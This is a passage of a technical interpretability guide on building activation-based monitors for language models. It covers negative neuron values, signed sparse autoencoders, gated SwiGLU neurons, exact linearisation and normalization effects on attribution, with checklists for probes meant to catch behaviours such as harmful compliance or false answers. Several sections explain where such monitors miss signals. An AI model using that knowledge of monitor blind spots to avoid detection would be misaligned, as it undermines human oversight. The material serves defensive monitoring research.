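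Negative values can distinguish between similar inputs. One neuron in Pythia 1.4B separates pairs such as "for" and "the", and in eight of its ten most widely separated pairs, both pre-activations were negative, one more so than the other. GELU can reverse the order of two such values, but they still differ. Anyone who labelled this neuron by its strongest positive examples would miss the distinction. This pattern is less common in Llama, where the most separated pairs usually have one positive and one negative value.

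The researchers also tested flipping the sign of negative values instead of removing them. For negative inputs to the top 2% of neurons, they replaced SiLU(z) with −SiLU(z), which keeps the size of each output the same. Perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277, whereas zeroing the negative values at the same 2% only about doubled it in Llama and Mistral. This comparison is slightly uneven because a flip changes each output twice as much as zeroing does. But SiLU never falls below −0.28, so the flip changes an output by at most 0.56, which is small next to many positive activations. The flip also did more damage than zeroing all of the same neurons' positive values.

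These results are a good reason to distrust monitors that count only strong positive activations, and neuron labels based only on top-activating examples. Still, zeroing only the positive values hurt performance more than zeroing only the negative ones. The tests covered grammar and general knowledge, so they don't show whether reading negative values would help detect deception or harmful compliance. An ordinary linear probe on the hidden layer already receives both signs, and a probe on the residual stream receives whatever these neurons write there.

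In a further analysis, Kong and colleagues found that clamping did more harm in layers with more negative–negative pairs. They also acknowledge that some of this correlation comes from the method itself, because clamping maps both members of such a pair to zero.

### Why a nonnegative dictionary needs two latents

Suppose a model represents temperature along a unit direction d in the residual stream. It adds αd, with α positive for hot things and negative for cold ones. A standard sparse autoencoder can't have a negative latent, so it needs one latent for d and another for −d:

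f₁ = ReLU(d·x), f₂ = ReLU(−d·x), α = f₁ − f₂

Sign splitting turns an α of 2 into (2, 0) and an α of −2 into (0, 2). A monitor that tracks only f₁ therefore reads 0 both for text about ice and for text unrelated to temperature.

In principle, one latent could cover the whole range. If α runs from −2 to 2, the dictionary's bias can include −2d, and a single latent can then count up from 0 to 4. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows why training tends to prefer a pair, by solving the case of data along a single line. The training objective is to minimize the average of

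‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the penalty on latents. If α is spread evenly from −2 to 2, the single latent averages 2 and the pair averages 1 in total. Both reconstruct x equally well, so the pair is cheaper. If α is instead 0 on 90% of tokens and 3 on the rest, one latent averages 0.3, and a second would have nothing to do.

When the penalty is small, the optimal zero point is the median of α, because the median minimizes the average distance to a set of values. If a variable is at its lowest value on more than half of all tokens, that value is the median, so the variable needs only one latent. A variable that varies on most tokens usually gets two.

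Such pairs are common among the latents that fire most often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) scores each latent against its closest partner by multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder weights by that of their decoder weights. Two exact opposites score 1, because −1 × −1 = 1. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The objective alone can produce these pairs, so finding one doesn't establish that the model treats the two latents as opposite concepts.

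### Dictionaries with signed latents

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, remove the need for pairs by letting latents go negative. They start from the TopK autoencoder, which keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. AbsTopK keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values, along with their signs:

u = Wᵀx + b_e

zᵢ = uᵢ if |uᵢ| is among the k largest, and 0 otherwise

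x̂ = Dz + b

For u = (3, −4, 1, −0.5) and k = 2, TopK gives (3, 0, 1, 0) and AbsTopK gives (3, −4, 0, 0). In one AbsTopK example, a single latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

The formula comes from treating the encoder as one step of an optimization method for finding sparse codes. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu show that ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU each correspond to a sparsity penalty or limit combined with a rule that latents can't be negative. (JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged.) AbsTopK keeps TopK's limit of k active latents but drops the rule against negative values.

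AbsTopK scored highest in 40 of 48 comparisons with TopK and JumpReLU, tied for first in one and lost seven. The comparisons covered six tasks at two layers in each of four models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen3-4B. The task closest to monitoring is sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents can classify text. AbsTopK did best on this task at six of the eight layers. On the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, it won at layer 18 (0.83, against 0.82 for TopK) and came last at layer 20 (0.81, against 0.84).

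Zhu and colleagues tested steering on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A higher HarmBench score here means safer behaviour. The figures below are for layer 18 of Qwen3-4B. The last row gives results for the usual steering vector, a difference of averages over labelled examples.

| Steering method | HarmBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 77.3 |
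| JumpReLU | 79.1 | 75.0 |
| TopK | 78.2 | 75.2 |
| AbsTopK | 81.3 | 75.9 |
| Difference of averages | 80.6 | 75.8 |

AbsTopK beat both nonnegative dictionaries on both tests at all four layers tested. On HarmBench, it did better than the difference of averages at one layer and slightly worse at the other three. Someone who can name the behaviour and collect examples of it therefore gains little from a signed dictionary, whose advantage is that it doesn't need labels.

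Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, built a different signed dictionary, in which the number of active latents can vary from token to token. Each latent first measures the activation along its own direction d and computes a gate value from the result:

t = d·(x − b), π = αt + β

The gate then decides whether the latent fires, and with which sign:

- a = ReLU(g₊t + m) if π > δ₊
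- a = −ReLU(−g₋t + m) if π < −δ₋
- a = 0 otherwise

Every symbol except x, t, π and a is a learned parameter. If α, the gains g and the thresholds δ are 1, and β, m and b are 0, then t values of 3, 0.5 and −3 give 3, 0 and −3. The threshold determines whether the latent fires, but the formula doesn't subtract it from the result, so weak and strong activations keep their proportions. The researchers found that using the same gain and threshold for positive and negative values didn't reduce accuracy, and they recommend that simpler version.

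A signed dictionary can be smaller. If a share p of features come in opposite pairs, it needs 1 − p/2 times as many latents. Each latent in the full version has three extra parameters, on top of one for each entry of the activation. For activations with 2,048 entries, the signed dictionary has fewer parameters overall when

(1 − p/2)(2,048 + 3) < 2,048

which holds when p is above 6/2,051, or about 0.3%.

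On artificial data with 128 signed directions, a signed dictionary with 128 latents reconstructed the data as well as a nonnegative one with 256. A nonnegative dictionary with 128 latents recovered almost nothing on the negative side.

In language models, the benefit of keeping negative values depended on which activations the dictionary was trained on. Wieciech and colleagues trained dictionaries on the MLP output, attention output and residual stream in the middle layers of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With 64 active latents per token, a signed dictionary with 16,384 latents explained at most 0.8 percentage points less of the variance than a nonnegative gated dictionary with 32,768, and sometimes explained more. Its share of dead latents, which never fire, was 35 to 82 percentage points lower.

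The signed dictionary has less of an advantage at equal width. With 16,384 latents in each dictionary, it explained 1.7 and 1.3 percentage points more of the variance in the two models' MLP outputs, but 0.8 and 0.6 points less in their attention outputs. On the residual stream, which many monitors read, the difference was 0.2 points or less. In SmolLM3's residual stream, the share of dead latents was also 10 points higher with the signed dictionary.

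Signed dictionaries can also be harder to train. With 32,768 latents on SmolLM3's residual stream, the sign-aware dictionary collapsed, explaining none of the variance at 64 active latents, while the other methods explained at least 99%. The collapse began within a few steps of when the thresholds started to train, and resetting the thresholds of dead latents prevented it. AbsTopK has no thresholds to destabilize, but on Pythia-1B's MLP output it explained 67% of the variance, compared with 71% for the nonnegative gated dictionary and 74% for the sign-aware one.

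### What the two ends of a signed latent mean

Arguments for signed latents usually start from pairs such as male and female or hot and cold. Wieciech and colleagues tested how typical these pairs are by sampling 150 sign-aware latents that fired in both directions. Two language models read unlabelled examples from each side and judged whether the two sides were opposites. Only two of the 135 latents with a consensus verdict were judged to be opposites. The models called 64% of the latents unrelated, about the same as for randomly matched sides from different latents (65%). The rates were similar for AbsTopK latents (59%) and opposite pairs of nonnegative latents (63%). The two models agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough, but the man–woman latent is clearly unusual.

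The mismatch comes from the geometry of the features and the limited number of latents. If two equally common features never occur together and their directions have cosine c, representing both on one line loses (1 + c)/2 of their combined strength. The loss is zero for exact opposites and one half for perpendicular features. When latents are scarce, training may put two features on one line despite some loss, because doing so frees a latent. The training objective does not reward pairing features with opposite meanings.

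Steering gives a different result. The researchers set each latent to a strongly positive value and then to a strongly negative one, and correlated the two sets of changes in next-token log-probabilities. They reversed the sign of the correlation, so 1 means exactly opposite effects. Sign-aware latents averaged 0.83 overall, but 0.52 at SmolLM3's attention output. AbsTopK latents scored between 0.83 and 0.99.

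Random directions of the same length scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing either way damaged the predictions similarly. Driving the two latents of a nonnegative pair in opposition scored even lower, from −0.38 to −0.71. A signed latent can therefore be used to steer in both directions even when nobody can name what its negative side represents. It helps to check what the negative side does before turning a latent down, because reducing one topic may in practice increase an unrelated one.

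### When nonnegative latents are the better choice

Many concepts have no opposite. For example, a latent for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge needs only zero and positive values. In a signed dictionary, that latent's negative values could represent another feature, and a monitor that raises an alarm on the latent's absolute value would then respond to both features.

Sharing a latent also loses information when both features are active at once. If one pushes the latent to 3 and the other to −2, its value is 1, which understates the first. Two nonnegative latents can represent both features if the features' directions aren't exactly opposite. In toy data with several opposite pairs, sign-aware dictionaries put each pair on a single latent fairly reliably only when one pair was active at a time. When two or more were active, they did so for fewer than 5% of pairs.

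Rectification also removes some interference, such as the false reading of −0.5 in the earlier example of three features sharing a plane. A signed latent keeps that reading unless its threshold is above 0.5, and a monitor could wrongly count the reading as evidence of an opposite concept.

Even a true two-ended concept may need separate treatment at each end. Overconfidence and excessive hedging might lie along one line, but they can differ in how often they occur and how serious a false alarm is. Using two nonnegative latents allows each end to have its own direction, label and threshold. For example, no single label would describe both ends of the neuron discussed earlier, which was high on speech verbs and lowest on "is" and "are".

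A nonnegative dictionary is a reasonable default for monitoring one-ended behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests. A signed dictionary makes more sense when it has to be small, when it is applied to MLP outputs, or when its latents will also be used to steer the model in both directions.

### Checking whether sign matters for a given monitor

Someone with labelled examples can test this before choosing a dictionary. Any vector of activations h splits into a positive part and a negative part:

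h₊ = max(h, 0), h₋ = max(−h, 0), h = h₊ − h₋

An ordinary linear probe computes w·h = w·h₊ − w·h₋, so it must give the two parts equal and opposite weights.

1. **Compare three probes.** Fit one to h, one to h₊ alone, and one to h₊ and h₋ side by side, and compare them on held-out examples. If h₊ alone does as well as the others, the monitor can ignore negative values. If h does better, it should keep them. If the side-by-side probe does best, the two ends carry different evidence and need separate weights. For example, if a behaviour occurs when a neuron is at −2 or 2 but not at 0, a threshold on h misses one end, while the side-by-side probe catches both. This test suits pre-activations, GELU or SwiGLU outputs and signed latents. It doesn't suit the raw coordinates of the residual stream, where rotating the axes would change which values count as negative.
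2. **Read both tails.** For each neuron or signed latent with a large weight in the probe, look at the examples with the lowest values as well as the highest, and label the two ends separately.
3. **Look for partners.** In a nonnegative dictionary, search for a second latent whose encoder and decoder weights both have a cosine near −1 with those of the first. If there is one, test f₁ and f₂ as separate inputs to the monitor, and also test their difference, f₁ − f₂.
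4. **Clamp the negative values.** Set the negative pre-activations of the probe's most important neurons to zero while the model runs, and measure the behaviour that the monitor is meant to catch. Repeat with the same number of random neurons, and with a larger group that raises perplexity equally. If only the first group changes the behaviour, the model is probably using those negative values to produce it.
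5. **Steer in both directions.** If the monitor's direction will also serve as a steering vector, add it and subtract it at the same strength, and do the same with a random vector of equal length. If adding and subtracting the vector shift the next-token log-probabilities in similar ways, as they do for the random vector, the vector is mostly causing damage at that strength.

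## Reading a gated neuron

A ReLU neuron multiplies the normalized input n′ by one weight vector. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies it by two, which give the gate g = w_gate·n′ and the up-projection u = w_up·n′. It then adds this vector to the residual stream:

SiLU(g) × u × w_out

Here w_out is the neuron's column of the down-projection matrix. A gated neuron therefore has two reading directions and one writing direction, and there is no single criterion for when it fires.

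### Four combinations of signs

The table shows one neuron's output, h = SiLU(g) × u, for a gate value g of 2 or −1 and an up-projection value u of 1.5 or −1.5.

| Gate | SiLU of the gate | Up-projection | Output h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.5 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 1.76 | −1.5 | −2.64 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 1.5 | −0.40 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −1.5 | 0.40 |

When the gate is at 2, the neuron can add a large multiple of w_out to the residual stream or subtract an equally large one, depending on the sign of the up-projection. Moving the gate to −1 makes the effect smaller and reverses its sign.

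The output alone isn't enough to tell which case produced it. An h of 0.40 also results from a gate of 0.5 and an up-projection of about 1.3, where both readings are positive instead of negative. An h of 0 can come from a shut gate, or from a wide-open gate and an up-projection of 0. "Firing" could reasonably mean a positive gate, a large output of either sign, or a large positive output, and these definitions pick out different tokens.

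The sign of the gate also affects how large the output can be. SiLU's minimum is −0.28, so when the gate is negative, the output is at most 0.28 times the size of the up-projection. There is no such limit when the gate is positive. If the gate is large and positive, doubling both it and the up-projection makes the output about four times as large, which is one source of extreme activations.

Even the sign of h is partly arbitrary. Reversing both the up weights and the output weights changes nothing that later layers receive:

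SiLU(g) × (−u) × (−w_out) = SiLU(g) × u × w_out

Negating both w_up and w_out would change h to −2.64 in the first row of the table, but the neuron would still add the same vector to the residual stream. Doubling w_up and halving w_out also leaves that vector unchanged, although it doubles h. A tool that labels neurons from their highest values of h therefore describes the inputs for which h happened to become positive in training. The gate's sign can't be flipped in the same way, because SiLU(−2) is −0.24 rather than −SiLU(2), which is −1.76.

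### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) sorted neurons by the angles between their three weight vectors. The method needs no input text, so it covers every neuron. Gerstner and Schütze applied it to 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The Gemma models use GeGLU, and the others use SwiGLU.

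They counted two vectors as aligned if the absolute value of their cosine was above 0.5. They ignored the sign of the cosine between the gate and output weights, because the reversal described above flips it without changing what the neuron does. This gives six classes. The last column describes a typical neuron with a positive gate.

| Class | Cosine of up and output weights | Gate aligned with output | Effect on the stream |
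|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Yes | Strengthens the one direction it reads |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | No | Strengthens the up direction if a separate gate condition holds |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Yes | Weakens the one direction it reads |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | No | Weakens the up direction if a separate gate condition holds |
| Proportional change | Near 0 | Yes | Adds or subtracts the gate direction, in proportion to the up-projection |
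| Orthogonal output | Near 0 | No | Writes a direction unlike either one it reads |

When the gate is slightly negative, SiLU reverses the sign, so an enrichment neuron weakly depletes and a depletion neuron weakly enriches.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write to a direction they also read, and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11 of 28. More than 80% of these neurons do conditional enrichment. The cosine threshold of 0.5 is a lenient standard for "the same direction", but it is far above the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions in the model's 3,072 dimensions, so chance doesn't explain these figures. In all 12 models, the median cosine between up and output weights is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the final layers. Gerstner and Schütze note that earlier work on GPT-2, which has no gates, found depletion mostly in earlier layers, so it is risky to assume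 that findings from older models carry over.

They suggest that the early neurons add related concepts, such as "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland", and that the late ones remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. If that's right, a monitor for something unrelated to the next token should read the stream before the last few layers. But they hadn't yet tested the idea by disabling neurons.

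In double checking, a neuron's two reading directions are nearly perpendicular, but both match the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept direction (1, 1). If both reading weights were (1, 0), inputs of (2, 0) and (2, 2) would each give Swish(2) × 2 = 1.76 × 2 = 3.52. With (1, 0) for the gate and (0, 1) for the up-projection, the neuron is more selective, because (2, 2) still gives 3.52 but (2, 0) gives 0.

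The neuron still isn't a simple "and". An input of (2, −1) gives −1.76, so a failed second check can produce a large negative output. It is also unclear how common double checking is. Gate and up weights are nearly perpendicular in most neurons, but so are most random pairs of vectors. The direct evidence comes from a handful of neurons that Gerstner and Schütze chose because they expected them to be interpretable.

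Two of those neurons, both in OLMo-7B, show how a neuron can be mislabeled. One promotes the word "when" if its output is negative, which happens in contexts where time-related words are likely next tokens but "when" isn't yet. A list of its highest outputs would show only the contexts in which it suppresses "when".

The other is a depletion neuron for "again". Its output weights point away from "again", so a positive h makes the word less likely. On the token "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate is slightly negative and the up-projection is positive, so h is negative and the neuron makes "again" more likely. Setting negative gate values to zero, as Kong and colleagues did, would remove this effect.

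### Holding the gate fixed

A gated layer becomes simpler if the gate values stay fixed at what they were for one particular input. SiLU(g) is then a list of constants, and the rest of the layer is linear:

m = W_down(SiLU(g) ⊙ W_up n′) = [W_down D W_up] n′

D is a diagonal matrix with the values of SiLU(g) on its diagonal. The three matrices in brackets multiply to a single matrix that exactly reproduces the layer's output for that input.

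Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, extended this to whole models. RMSNorm is linear once its divisor is fixed, and attention is linear once the weights on earlier tokens are fixed. If x₁ to x_k are the input embeddings, the final vector is then

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_kx_k

with one matrix J per input token. Golden tested this on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the sum matched the real output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The method requires linear layers without bias terms, which many open models have.

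The same construction works for intermediate layers, so someone investigating an alarm can use it to break down a probe's score. For a probe with weights w on the residual stream, the score minus the probe's bias is exactly the sum of one term per token, w·(J₁x₁) + w·(J₂x₂) and so on. Many other attribution methods only approximate the score. Golden's full calculation took about 10 seconds for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B, so it is practical for reviewing a few alarms but not for continuous monitoring. An approximate version that keeps only the strongest directions handled 100 tokens.

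With the gate fixed, a neuron's output is a linear map of its up-projection u, but this map holds only for the input that produced it. For example, if the gate is 2 before the SiLU activation, the map is 1.76u, which correctly gives 2.64 when u is 1.5. If another input has a gate of −1 and the same u, the fixed map still gives 2.64, but the true output is −0.40.

Small changes cause errors too. If the gate rises from 2 to 2.1, the true output rises to 2.81, but the fixed map predicts no change. In a ReLU layer, one matrix is valid for every input that turns the same neurons on and off. Golden calls the gated case pointwise linear instead of piecewise linear. So a builder can't compute a gated layer's map on a few typical prompts and reuse it as a monitor.

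Two exact calculations can also attribute the same output to different directions. Fixing the gate attributes the whole output to the up direction. Writing h as [σ(g) × u] × g and fixing the bracket also gives 2.64, but attributes it to the gate direction. If a word in a prompt matters because it opens a gate, the first calculation may attribute nothing to it. Removing or replacing words and running the model again is a better way to find such words.

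### Features spread across gated neurons

A gated layer can contain a feature that hardly shows in any single neuron. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) compared gated and ungated layers in one-layer transformers. One task was to compute the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. Ungated networks are known to solve this task with neurons whose activations rise and fall in waves as a + b increases.

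To measure this, they averaged each neuron's activation for every value of (a + b) mod 113 and split the result into frequencies. A neuron's Fourier concentration is the share of the power at its strongest frequency, so a pure wave scores 1. They scored the layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, in the same way. The two layers had almost the same number of parameters, and both solved the task with about 100% accuracy.

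| Measure | Ungated layer | Gated layer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 512 | 340 |
| Average concentration of single neurons | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Concentration of the first principal component | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Variance within the first ten components | 85.8% | 100.0% |

Single neurons were about half as periodic in the gated layer as in the ungated one, but the gated layer's main directions were slightly more periodic, and ten of them accounted for all the variance. The results varied a lot between the five training runs, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.12 for the single-neuron scores. The gap was clearer in a second task, adding 7 to three-digit numbers, where the average score with 128 neurons per layer was 0.45 without gates and 0.07 with them.

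The multiplication appears to be the cause. In one run on the first task, the gate values scored 0.36 and the up-projections 0.37, not far below the ungated layer's 0.44, but their product scored 0.22. The product of two waves explains why this can happen:

cos(5θ) × cos(8θ) = ½cos(3θ) + ½cos(13θ)

Each wave on the left has a concentration of 1. The product has two frequencies of equal power, so its concentration is 0.5. Even so, linear probes recovered the answer with 100% accuracy from the products, as they did from the gate values and the up-projections.

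A monitor that thresholds one gated neuron may therefore miss a feature that a probe over the whole layer detects easily. Testing the gate and up-projection separately is also worthwhile, since either may track the feature more cleanly than h does. A few principal components can be enough for the probe, but only if the feature causes much of the variation. It did in a network trained on one arithmetic task, but a rare behaviour in a large model might cause very little. In that case, fitting the probe to labelled examples is better than relying on the largest components.

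Large models show a similar spread. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) predicted whether Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3-8B would answer a question falsely. They took readings at the last token of the prompt, part of the chat template that follows the question. They ranked all the SwiGLU neurons by how much each neuron's behavior differed before true and false answers, scaled by the length of its output weights. They then fitted linear probes to the top neurons, using as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The table gives AUROC on questions held out from the ranking.

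| Probe input | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked neurons | 82.5% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| Random neurons | 82.9% | 75.3% | 76.8% |
| Lowest-ranked neurons | 50.7% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Last layer's residual stream | 79.7% | 72.7% | 73.6% |

Random neurons did at least as well as the selected ones, so thousands of neurons must share the signal. Selection did help with very small sets. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions not used in the ranking, the chosen neurons beat random ones from the same layers at every size from 4 to 256, and the gap was largest for the smallest set. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, selection never helped in Qwen. The study had no ungated models for comparison, so its results don't show whether gating causes the spread.

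The residual stream's last layer is also a weak baseline. When Derogar Odolou and colleagues chose the best layer on separate data and used small neural networks as probes, neurons beat the residual stream by one percentage point or less on TriviaQA, a small gain for the extra work of reading neurons across many layers.

They also compared three ways of turning a gated neuron into one number: h − g, h − u and h − gu. The first two scored within one point of each other in all three models. The third did worse in Mistral, at 77.9%, and about as well or slightly worse in the others. It equals SiLU(−g) × u, the output the neuron would have if the sign of g were flipped, so it is largest when g is strongly negative and the neuron's actual output is close to zero. Its scores, between 73% and 78%, suggest that negative gate values contain useful information, much of which the neuron's output suppresses.

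### Copying a gated layer

Instead of labelling the original neurons, a builder can train a more interpretable layer to imitate them. A common choice is a transcoder, a very wide MLP in which only a few neurons are active for any token. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, proposed an alternative named Mixture of Decoders, which computes

output = (Ca) ⊙ (Dz)

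The vector z is an ordinary hidden layer with about as many neurons as the original, and D turns it into a basic output. The vector a has one coefficient for each of up to 86,015 small experts. Only a few coefficients are above zero for any token (32 in the experiments below). Each active expert rescales the entries of the basic output differently. A monitor can track the experts while z stays dense and unlabelled.

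Because z is dense, it can have any activation function, and the choice affects the error. Llama-3.2-3B uses SwiGLU, and in copies of one of its layers, a SwiGLU hidden layer gave almost ten times less squared error than one with ReLU or GELU. In copies of layers from GPT-2 and two Pythia models, all of which use GELU, a GELU hidden layer gave as little as half the error of a ReLU one.

The SwiGLU version's extra projection accounts for only about 4% of the copy's 604 million parameters, so size probably doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the original multiplies two readings, and an ungated layer needs many neurons to approximate a product. The comparison covers one gated model and a fixed amount of training, so longer training might reduce the difference.

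A poor copy is a problem for monitoring because its features may describe computations the original model doesn't perform. Anyone replacing or imitating a SwiGLU layer should start with a gated form and measure the reconstruction error before labelling features. But a closer copy isn't necessarily easier to interpret. Individual experts did about as well as transcoder neurons on 24 text-classification tasks, and slightly worse on tasks about single names.

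### Labelling a gated neuron

1. Record g, u and h for every token in a large and varied sample of text. Check the names in the code first, because notation differs. *Prox* (2026), for example, writes h for SiLU(g) alone and s for the product.
2. Sort the tokens into the four sign combinations. In each group, read the examples with the largest outputs, positive or negative, along with some random ones, and write a separate description for any group that has sizeable outputs.
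3. Work out what the neuron writes. In later layers, multiplying w_out by the matrix that produces token scores shows roughly which tokens it promotes when h is positive. When h is negative, the effect reverses.
4. Compute the cosines between the three weight vectors. A strongly negative cosine between w_up and w_out warns that the neuron may weaken the concept that sets it off.
5. Write the label as a condition and an effect, such as "when a time expression is likely and 'when' is not, promotes 'when'". Then find new text that meets only half of the condition, and check that the output changes as the label predicts.
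6. Set the neuron's output to zero and measure the behaviour of interest. A neuron can predict a behaviour without helping to cause it.
7. Before using the neuron in a monitor, compare it with random neurons from the same layer and with a linear probe on the whole layer.

Several results of these checks point to a wrong label:

| Result | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| The most negative outputs are as large as the most positive ones but come from unrelated text | The label covers only one side of the neuron |
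| Tokens that fit the label have large outputs of both signs | The label describes the gate and leaves out the up-projection |
| Many tokens that fit the label have outputs near zero | The label captures only one of the two readings |
| The neuron makes the labelled concept less likely | The label describes what the neuron reads and not what it writes |
| The label fits large outputs but fails on small ones | The neuron behaves differently when its gate is slightly negative |
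| Random neurons predict the behaviour equally well | The signal is spread over the layer, and the label gives one neuron too much credit |

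## Allowing for normalization when interpreting a reading

In a pre-norm model, attention and MLP layers work on a normalized copy of the residual stream. Two streams can therefore produce very different probe scores and still give the next layer exactly the same input.

### What each normalization discards

Let c be any positive number, k any number and **1** the vector whose entries are all 1. Then, ignoring the tiny constant ε,

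RMSNorm(cx) = RMSNorm(x)

LayerNorm(cx + k**1**) = LayerNorm(x)

Multiplying x by c also multiplies the divisor by c, so the two factors cancel. Adding k to every entry raises the mean by k, which LayerNorm then subtracts. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so it discards only the length of x.

For example, doubling (1, 2, 3) and adding 10 to each entry gives (12, 14, 16). LayerNorm turns both vectors into (−1.22, 0, 1.22), while RMSNorm turns (1, 2, 3) into (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) and (12, 14, 16) into (0.85, 0.99, 1.14). A probe that adds up the raw entries scores the two vectors 6 and 42. In a LayerNorm model, that probe separates two states that give the next layer the same input.

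If every normalization in a pre-norm model is a LayerNorm, the mean of the stream doesn't affect the output, because each LayerNorm subtracts it. Steering that changes only the mean would therefore do nothing, even though a probe may predict well from it.

The stream's length matters only when something is added to it. A layer gives the same output a for x and for 2x, but the next layer normalizes x + a or 2x + a, so a is half as large relative to the longer stream. An addition of length 5 at right angles to the stream turns a stream of length 10 by 27 degrees, but a stream of length 100 by only 3 degrees. This also applies to steering vectors.

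But dividing by a small number enlarges whatever is left. A normalization placed after an activation function can therefore restore features that the function shrank. This happened with SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret.

### One divisor for every component

The stream after the last layer is a sum of components x = c₁ + c₂ + …, namely the token's embedding and the output of every attention and MLP layer. Direct logit attribution uses this sum to divide a token's output score, or logit, among the components. With RMSNorm, the share of component c is

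DLA(c) = u·(α ⊙ c)/r(x)

where u is the token's row in the output matrix, α is the gain and r(x) is the root mean square of the whole stream. The shares add up exactly to the logit. But r(x) depends on every component, so a share doesn't show what would happen without c. For that, the divisor has to change too:

direct effect(c) = u·(α ⊙ x)/r(x) − u·(α ⊙ (x − c))/r(x − c)

Treating the share as the effect assumes that the divisor stays the same, which researchers call freezing the scale. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), for example, states this assumption explicitly.

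Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4), the sum of components (3, 0) and (0, 4), and a token's logit is the first entry after RMSNorm. The divisor is 3.54, so the logit is 0.85. Attribution that holds this divisor fixed gives the second component a share of 0, because its first entry is 0. But removing that component reduces the divisor to 2.12 and raises the logit to 1.41, so its actual effect is to lower the logit by 0.57.

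The same problem affects attributions of a probe's score on normalized activations, as well as Golden's token-by-token breakdown, which also holds every divisor fixed.

Post-norm models are even harder to interpret because they normalize the residual stream after each addition, so the final vector is no longer a sum of components. To see what a post-norm chess-playing network would predict from an intermediate layer, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) sets the output of all later attention and MLP layers to zero but keeps their normalizations.

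### Confidence neurons

Some neurons affect the output almost entirely by changing the normalization divisor. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies neurons in the last MLP layer that have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. The paper calls them entropy neurons, though others call them confidence neurons.

These neurons write to directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. Writing to them increases the residual stream's norm, so the final normalization divides the stream by a larger number and all the logits shrink. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Halving the logits changes these to 73% and 27%, so the model becomes less confident but its top choice stays the same.

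To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 random neurons, the two results were about the same. For six confidence neurons in GPT-2 Small, freezing the divisor removed much of the effect, and sometimes most of it. They found similar neurons in models up to LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so the mechanism doesn't depend on that step.

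Direct logit attribution would rank these neurons among the least important in the layer. Overlooking them is a serious problem for anyone studying how a model expresses uncertainty, for example to find out why it assigns high probability to a false answer.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If the divisor were a constant, attribution would be exact. Heimersheim (2024) noted in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that the rest of LayerNorm doesn't prevent this, because one can fold the mean subtraction, gain and bias into the neighbouring weights. The divisor also varies little from token to token, except at the first position and at end-of-text tokens. Even so, replacing all the divisors in GPT-2 Small with constants simultaneously broke the model beyond repair, although replacing them gradually while fine-tuning worked.

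Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each divisor with its average over a batch of text, in this order:

1. the normalizations before the MLPs, from the first layer to the last
2. those for attention's queries and keys, which determine where each head looks
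3. those for attention's values, which determine what it copies
4. the final normalization before the output matrix

In GPT-2 Small, the removals ran from step 20 to step 104 of 300, with about half a million tokens per step. In GPT-2 XL, the last removal came at step 722 of 800. An extra training penalty kept the spread of the stream's entries similar across tokens. An earlier version without this penalty worked on GPT-2 Small but failed on larger models.

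The table compares the results with control models that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. It shows the average loss per token on OpenWebText, which was used for fine-tuning, and on a filtered version of The Pile.

| Model | OpenWebText, control | OpenWebText, no LayerNorm | Filtered Pile, control | Filtered Pile, no LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
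| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

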